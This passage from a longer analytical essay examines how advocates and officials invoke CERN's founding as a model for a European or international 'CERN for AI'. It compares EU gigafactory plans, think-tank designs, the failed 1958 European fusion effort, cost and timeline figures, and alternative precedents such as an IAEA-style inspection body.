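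The list also includes CERN's concentration of talent, funding and infrastructure in one place. This is accurate for the accelerators. But the Convention also gives CERN the task of promoting cooperation outside the laboratory, including in theoretical physics, and CERN's theory group worked in Copenhagen until 1957. CAIRNE's own plan for a hub with a network of clusters is closer to this mixed arrangement than to complete concentration.

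Finally, Hoos and Irgens argue that CERN benefits all its members, because scientists come for a time and take what they have learned home. The Convention provides for exchanges of scientists and advanced training, but the benefits did not reach every member automatically. The historical essay in Shells and Pebbles describes members that could not form even one university group in the field in the late 1950s and early 1960s, while larger members could train people on their own accelerators. From the early 1960s, CERN ran training in Geneva and in member countries, and lent instruments to national laboratories. This also helped CERN, because more groups could then take part in its experiments.

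### The European Commission's use of the name

In her July 2024 guidelines for a second term, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI research council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". *EU needs a CERN moment*, an opinion piece from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, treated this as an endorsement of a CERN for AI. Her comparison is historically sound, because states did pool money to found CERN, but it commits the Commission to very little, since pooling can take many forms.

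At a summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen applied the CERN comparison to a new project, "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for training AI models. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said that they should replicate CERN's success story. CERN, she said, has the world's largest particle accelerator and lets the best minds work together. Researchers, entrepreneurs and investors would work together in the gigafactories, and companies would combine their data. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) quotes her calling the scheme a "unique public-private partnership, akin to a CERN for AI". It was to have a €20 billion fund and four sites, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

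Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of playing with words, and find no CERN model in any of its initiatives. They quote von der Leyen as saying in Paris that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The published text of the speech does not contain those words, but it is marked "check against delivery", so she may have added them when speaking. Their objection does not depend on the quotation. The gigafactories have several sites, private investors and a legal basis in EU law rather than a treaty of their own, so they lack at least three of CAIRNE's six attributes. Like CERN, they offer equipment too expensive for most of their users to buy, but so does a commercial data centre that rents out computing time.

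The gap has since widened. The EU adopted a regulation on public support for gigafactories in early 2026, and the Commission opened the competition on 30 July. Its tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). By then the number of sites had risen to as many as seven. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that the EU and its member states would contribute about €10 billion and private investors about €20 billion, but that only around €1 billion was committed. She also noted that the chips would come from America, which weakens the claim to sovereignty. The Commission wants the centres running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

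No consortium had made an offer for the AI gigafactories by October. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December. CERN's founders had trouble getting states to commit, but they never had to wait for companies to bid.

The research council separately became part of the EU's plans for using AI in science. In June 2025, CERN commented on these plans in *A European Strategy for AI in science*, a joint response with EMBL, ESO and ILL, Europe's laboratories for molecular biology, southern astronomy and neutron research. It opens by describing AI as a set of methods for generating hypotheses, running experiments and analysing data. RAISE, the scheme that resulted from the EU's plans, is broader than that. In *The RAISE trilemma*, CFG welcomes the strategy behind the scheme for covering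 fundamental research on the safety and robustness of AI as well as AI's use in other sciences. Hoos and Irgens are less impressed, and describe the Commission's AI-for-science programme as largely a bundle of calls for research grants.

### Proof of speed, or a model for the world

CFG uses the precedent to argue that Europe can move fast. In *CERN for AI*, their 2024 design for such an institution, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues write that efforts like the original CERN "can rapidly expand the scientific frontier". "Rapidly" needs qualifying, because almost ten years passed between de Broglie's message and the completion of the proton synchrotron in November 1959. That was quick for a machine of a kind nobody had built before, and the machine did put Europe at the frontier. But physicists at Brookhaven had invented the strong focusing that made its high energy affordable, and CERN's best-known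 discoveries came much later. Carlo Rubbia and Simon van der Meer received the Nobel prize in 1984 for their work on the W and Z particles, thirty years after the Convention came into force.

CFG and CAIRNE also propose different institutions based on the same example. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* recommends a Joint Undertaking, a research body set up under EU law, and CFG would accept private co-funding after screening. CAIRNE wants a treaty and only public money. The founding story cannot settle this disagreement, though CAIRNE's proposal is closer to what the states did in 1953.

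Others want more than a European laboratory. Around mid-2024, Chatham House reported growing interest in an international coalition for AI research, possibly devoted to safety. It quoted Ian Hogarth, chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, in support of controlled, centralised research without a profit motive, and cited the AI researcher Gary Marcus as another advocate. According to its short history of CERN, leading scientists including Bohr lobbied governments for an international particle physics laboratory, which was established in 1954 "under the umbrella of UNESCO".

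Both details are misleading. Bohr took part in the planning and later directed the theory group, but in 1951 his institute was at the centre of the Anglo-Danish alternative to Auger's laboratory. UNESCO sponsored the preparations, but CERN had its own treaty, council and budget. Mentioning UNESCO also makes CERN sound more global than it was. Its founders were eleven Western European states and Yugoslavia, and the Soviet bloc took no part. Chatham House has firmer evidence of wider reach in CERN's influence on later organisations in molecular biology and astronomy, although those are European too.

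### Amaldi in place of de Broglie

Konrad Seifert tells the story differently in a newsletter essay that defends CFG against criticism from the Australian AI professor Toby Walsh. Seifert regards CERN's official history as an exercise in diplomacy and makes Amaldi the hero. In this telling, de Broglie lent his name and did little else, while Amaldi put the ideas together, kept up the network and persuaded governments. Seifert labels the essay "~propaganda" and calls it a "patchwork of inferences" from twenty hours of research. These caveats are candid, but they apply to the whole essay, and some of its claims are much better founded than others.

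Accounts by historians and participants support much of this story. Amaldi's group was already looking into accelerators and their costs before the Florence conference, and he later ran the provisional organisation and helped bring Britain in. De Broglie proposed a laboratory but declined to set out a plan for it. Seifert also includes American interests and the question of West Germany, which Hoos and Irgens leave out.

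Seifert's essay is more certain about American motives than the historians are. Krige suggested that Rabi excluded a reactor mainly so that West Germany could take part, but Rabi himself gave a broader reason. Seifert writes that the Americans acted quickly to include West Germany and to slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe. He first says that Rabi drafted the resolution "plausibly with help from the Department of Defense", then takes that department's support for granted in the concluding section. According to Krige, the State Department authorised the speech. Seifert also guesses, without giving evidence, that all this may have delayed French nuclear weapons by two to ten years, but France had its own atomic energy commission, which CERN did not replace.

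Seifert also understates the French role, given what Auger, Dautry and de Rose did to get the laboratory started. The essay is wrong that the council moved from Copenhagen to Switzerland in 1954. The theory group was in Copenhagen, and it stayed there for another three years.

Seifert concludes that people without academic credentials can get such things done, and that "the next Amaldis" will build a CERN for AI. Amaldi is an odd example, because he was the leading nuclear physicist in Rome and a former member of Enrico Fermi's celebrated group, and he could write to people like Rabi's colleagues as a peer. His career is better evidence that persistence matters than that credentials are unnecessary.

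### A "foundational myth"

The *Shells and Pebbles* essay, published in March 2025 by a historian of European scientific cooperation, discusses an earlier appeal to CERN. In 2016 Carlos Moedas, then the EU's research commissioner, wrote that modern science diplomacy among European nations was born with CERN. The essay calls this a "foundational myth" and objects that countries had cooperated in science long before, for example to observe the transits of Venus in the eighteenth century. CERN also did not belong to the EU or its predecessors. Their memberships differed, they did not cooperate during the Cold War, and formal links came only in the 1990s and early 2000s. This also bears on von der Leyen's comparison, since she invokes for the EU a success that its predecessors had no part in.

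The essay does not dismiss the myth entirely, and gives four reasons why CERN became such a strong symbol. Its founding coincided with the movement for European unity. It benefited from public enthusiasm for the atom, although it did no work on nuclear energy. It brought former enemies together, along with communist Yugoslavia, in the name of peaceful science. It was also well run, so it lasted and produced results. The essay ends by partly excusing Moedas.

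CERN's founders wanted different things, which helps explain why AI advocates can so easily use its story. Because the laboratory succeeded, people can credit its success to whichever aim resembles their own. Hoos and Irgens emphasize recovery and independence, and von der Leyen emphasizes shared equipment. The short version of the story omits the disputes that would complicate these accounts.

The name "CERN for AI" is also used for plans that differ from CERN itself. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, lists a decentralised international network for sharing computing power, data and talent, described as a "CERN for AI". Kettmaier (2026), in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, imagines a European CERN for AI as a constitution written in infrastructure, with local and regional nodes, and says it would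 not be a new treaty.

Some AI researchers have objected to the label "CERN for AI" from the start. According to Rüland, members of ELLIS, a rival group that wanted a network of AI laboratories, argued that the name was misleading because computing power, unlike a collider, does not have to be in one place. They preferred to model their network on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, whose promoters, Rüland points out, had once campaigned for it as a "Conseil Européen de la Recherche Biologique", a CERN for biology.

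## Do the conditions that made CERN possible hold for AI?

CERN's founding supports a CERN for AI only if the circumstances that made it work also exist for AI. Wright (2023) set out to check this in *CERN to CERN for AI Mechanism Mapping*, a project for an AI governance course by the training organisation BlueDot. Mechanism mapping is a policy research method in which the analyst sets out how a policy produced its results in one place, lists what each step depended on, and looks for the same things in the new place. Wright found some proposals vague, and could not tell whether their goal was safer AI or more capable AI. The comparison with CERN might therefore give people a "false sense that we know how to implement" such an organisation. The goal matters because an institute that tests other people's models needs far less than a laboratory that builds its own.

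### A subject with little direct use

High-energy physics had no direct use in weapons or power, so states could share it without giving up much advantage. AI has military and commercial uses, and advocates of a CERN for AI cite them to justify its cost. CFG wants its proposed institution to improve Europe's competitiveness and security "from day one". In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki object that earlier proposals "focused narrowly on AI usage in science and academia", though that focus would be closer to what CERN's founders chose.

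In 1958 CERN's members had to decide whether to cooperate on a more valuable subject, nuclear fusion. Fusion joins light nuclei and releases energy, as in stars and hydrogen bombs. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had studied it in secret since the early 1950s, but that year they published much of their work on controlled fusion, which might one day drive power stations. An attempt to organise joint European fusion research through CERN failed (Hof 2025, *Fusion divided*).

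CERN had its own reasons to be interested in fusion. The proton synchrotron was nearing completion, and the managers worried about losing the people who had built it. John Adams, the British engineer in charge of the machine, already knew the magnet technology that fusion experiments needed. In May 1958 Adams and Bakker, by then director-general, planned a joint study group with Euratom. The group's remit came to include a possible European fusion centre.

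France and Italy, which were behind in fusion, wanted to collaborate. Britain was ahead and wanted only an informal survey, without Euratom as a partner. The states outside Euratom blocked the plan at the council meeting on 20 June. A week later the council adopted a British version, under which the group would review the field but do no research and make no binding recommendations. An adviser to the British delegation admitted privately that others might see its efforts as "sabotage". On 3 July Britain signed a defence agreement with the United States that restored their nuclear collaboration, and sharing too much in Europe could have put that collaboration at risk.

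After three meetings the group did not recommend a joint laboratory. CERN's management then advised staying out of a field with commercial and strategic significance. Britain built its own fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford, and made Adams its first director. The study group, which Adams called "a private club with no offices, no officers and no funds", lasted until 1964.

Hof attributes the delay mainly to British opposition, but there were other causes. Nobody knew which of several devices would work, so there was a scientific case for trying them separately. Some Scandinavians also feared that fusion research would weaken high-energy physics at CERN. By about 1970 the experiments were becoming so large that the British authorities changed their minds, and a joint European machine started up at Culham in 1983. The pursuit of national advantage had helped delay cooperation by about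 25 years, which would be a very long time in AI.

The fusion case is a stronger argument against a worldwide CERN for AI than against a European one. CFG's proposed founders are the EU and its close neighbours, together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. None of them leads in AI, so most, like France and Italy in 1958, have more to gain than to lose from sharing. A worldwide project would need the leaders to share. Chatham House notes that most leading laboratories are in the United States and China, and says it is arguably harder to start an international body now than just after the war.

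Advocates can reply that they could choose their subject as carefully as the physicists did. Companies may underinvest in robustness tests, auditing tools and data for finding biases, and states could share these without sharing the most capable models. Chatham House cautions that AI safety also involves values and social effects, and that some risks appear only once people use a system. Even so, safety research is probably AI's closest equivalent to high-energy physics around 1950. It is close enough to the valuable technology to attract money, though methods that make a model more reliable also make it easier to sell.

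### Open results

The Convention requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. CFG would make openness the default but divide research programmes into two security tiers. Lower-tier programmes would mostly work through networks of universities and companies. Upper-tier programmes, such as cybersecurity research that could also help attackers, would almost always use in-house teams with very little outside collaboration.

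The institution would also restrict access to its most advanced models as they became more dangerous. At first it would release them openly. It would share the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of riskier models only with vetted firms, under a secure licence. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers use those models through a controlled service.

CFG argues that secrecy would be the exception. Researchers who hid information without a clear security reason could have their programme closed, and at least a quarter of resources would go to fundamental work on subjects such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The institution would therefore still have a good deal to publish. But it would have to keep deciding what to hide, and those decisions would get harder as its models improved. CERN avoided this problem by choosing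 a subject in which it had little to hide. Countries with partial membership would also have no access to the upper tier, so they might see least of the most successful work.

### Rivals with more money

No company was building large accelerators in the 1950s. CERN's main competitor, Brookhaven, was a publicly funded laboratory, and CERN's designers could adopt its idea of strong focusing within months. AI companies have reason to keep their technical ideas to themselves. Chatham House expects that a public institute would depend on these companies for information about the most capable systems, and that lagging behind the companies could make it less attractive to researchers.

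CFG estimates that its proposed institution would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. When CFG published its design in early 2025, Microsoft alone was planning to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, more than twice CFG's three-year budget. The largest technology companies have raised their capital spending again for 2026.

CFG answers that money is not the only factor, and cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that nearly matched the leading models with comparatively few resources. It also argues that research on trustworthiness could still shape the whole field. This is a fair reply for an institution that studies reliability, which may not need the best model. It is weaker for CFG's longer-term aim of advancing the most capable systems, because richer competitors can also use any cheaper method.

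Recruitment is a related difficulty. CERN's managers worried about losing staff to universities, but Juijn and colleagues report that leading AI companies offer top researchers millions of dollars in equity. CERN itself now turns to industry for AI. *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CERN signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to build a model trained on billions of simulated collisions.

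A public body could also avoid competing on computing power. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year. The scholars would develop concepts for governing AI, as researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, did for nuclear strategy. This would be affordable, but it would give up the shared equipment that CERN was founded to provide.

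### What would the machine be?

CFG writes that CERN began with "an aspiration and not a definite result to deliver". That describes the 1949 Lausanne conference reasonably well, but the 1953 treaty specified two accelerators, and Kowarski credited part of the project's momentum to how ambitious the larger one was.

The most obvious equivalent of an accelerator is a very large computing centre. Governments can specify its size and price, and Chatham House points out that they could add chips in stages, which is much easier than enlarging an accelerator. But companies already build such centres, and CFG gives AI chips an average life of about four years, so members would have to keep buying new chips.

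The target could instead be a particular model. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition to fund one project to train a frontier model (one near the limit of current capabilities). The winner will get up to 2.5% of the total capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the body responsible for them. A model is a definite product, but competitors may overtake it before the project ends, whereas an accelerator stays useful after someone builds a bigger one.

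Other plans set out subjects to study. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists those two subjects along with physical AI and "world models", which are systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave. A finance ministry could not easily tell when the laboratory had achieved these research priorities.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, proposes a better candidate in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wants a coalition of countries and companies to begin by building highly secure chips and data centres. He writes that existing AI data centres are either big and insecure or small and secure. One that was both big and secure would be new, as the proton synchrotron was. It would also suit a joint project, because individual companies have little power to make chip manufacturers put security first. Engineers could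 test its security by trying to break in. But Brundage means it as the first step toward a project that would become the leading developer of AI, and the agreement needed for that is much harder to get.

### How long would it take?

The Convention entered into force nearly four years and ten months after de Broglie's message at Lausanne, and a working proton synchrotron took about ten years. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported an EU envoy's warning on 30 November. Twelve months after Lausanne, the physicists had just settled on an accelerator, and by eighteen months Auger's consultants had held their first meeting.

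This is CFG's main argument against a treaty. CFG prefers a Joint Undertaking, and points out that one, EuroHPC, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But an institution that is legally set up quickly can still be slow to hire. EU auditors, cited in CFG's own notes, found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff in 2023, after struggling to recruit specialists.

CERN's timetable also looks faster when measured from a concrete plan. About a year passed between the consultants' meeting in May 1951 and the first session of the provisional council, which could hire designers and begin work while governments negotiated the treaty.

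The cost of that provisional stage is the most useful part of the precedent for AI. The consultants asked for $200,000 to $250,000, or 0.7% to 0.9% of the first seven-year estimate of $27.3 million. The same share of CFG's €30–35 billion would be roughly €220–320 million. This is only an illustration, since CFG's figure covers three years rather than seven, and nobody has proposed such a stage on these terms. But it shows that governments could pay for a serious design and find out who was willing to join before committing to the full amount.

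The money would not go as far in AI. Dahl's group could plan an accelerator with drawings and modest experiments, but AI researchers need many chips to learn whether a method works at scale. CFG estimates that €400 million bought and connected about 5,000 advanced chips in early 2025. At that price, €220–320 million would cover 2,750 to 4,000 chips, with nothing left for salaries. Companies were then building clusters of more than 100,000. CERN's provisional organisation also overspent. It used nearly 3% of the laboratory's planned cost, and the same share of CFG's budget would be about €850 million to €1 billion.

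European governments may be about to try something of that size. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports an agreement to set up a European Future AI Lab, which has initial funding of over €1 billion and is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027. The lab seems to have grown out of the European Commission's Frontier AI Initiative. In *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*, the Commission invited developers, investors and industrial companies to a first meeting for that initiative on 23 April 2026. If the lab opens on time, it will do so about a year after that meeting, which is about as long as the provisional council took after the consultants' meeting. However, the lab will be a public-private venture, and its stated purpose is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers.

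### CERN's name on a different institution

CFG seems to keep the name partly because von der Leyen had already used it, and it presents its design as an answer to her call. It also borrows some features of CERN, such as an initial commitment of about seven years from members and different levels of membership. It bases the way research would work on ARPA, the American defence research agency (now DARPA) that funded the forerunner of the internet.

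ARPA gives programme directors money and wide freedom to pursue one difficult goal for a limited time, usually by funding teams elsewhere. CFG would give each new director three months to plan a programme and defend it before experts, and approved programmes would run for five to seven years. CFG expects most to fail, and suggests that one success in ten might be enough. This approach suits a field where nobody knows which method will work, but it is almost the opposite of CERN, whose members put most of their money into one large machine.

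CFG asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare six existing legal models, including CERN and Euratom. The Good Lobby judged a Joint Undertaking the best fit for these aims. Such a body can take money from the EU, national governments and companies, develop commercial products, and set its own pay. A treaty organisation could do some of this, but each state would have to ratify the terms.

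The faster route would give up some of the equality among CERN's members. Each CERN member has one vote, but CFG suggests weighting votes partly by contribution. Britain and Switzerland helped to found CERN as equals, while non-EU states usually enter a Joint Undertaking through their association with EU research programmes. CFG would give companies only an advisory role in governance, to keep control public. Chatham House also worries about companies capturing a new institution, and it sees CERN's equal votes as protection against both corporate influence and domination by one state.

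### Other precedents

Brundage favours a CERN for AI but is unsure about keeping the term, because people can mean different things by it, including which countries belong, whether the project replaces private laboratories or works alongside them, and who profits. Brundage slightly prefers it to "Manhattan Project for AI", and mentions the International Space Station, the satellite consortium Intelsat and the fusion project ITER as other possible models. Brundage sees a larger problem in the idea's low "policy readiness level", meaning that nobody has a detailed plan that would make it worthwhile for companies and states to join.

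Some people who fear catastrophic risks from AI would abandon the comparison with CERN. They argue that a new European laboratory would trail the leading companies by two or three generations of models, and that a safety institute without powers would not change what the companies do. They think merging the leading developers into one project during a pause might help, but consider it unrealistic. They would prefer that governments agree on limits that no developer may cross, then create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to check that states keep their commitments.

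This argument assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. If nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe, inspectors could stop dangerous projects but could not supply the missing science. Nuclear history is also less encouraging than it sounds. The UN commission created in 1946 never agreed on international control of atomic energy. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which set the limits that most IAEA inspections now enforce, came only in 1968. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a strict agreement of this kind, but concedes that verification could leak sensitive information and that the world would forgo some benefits of AI.

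The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) combines the two precedents. Its inspection agency would let countries import large numbers of chips only if they made verifiable commitments to use them safely. Its CERN for AI would centralize the training of frontier models in one facility and share the models under the agency's supervision. This would remove the problem of richer private rivals by giving the laboratory a monopoly, which CERN never had or needed.
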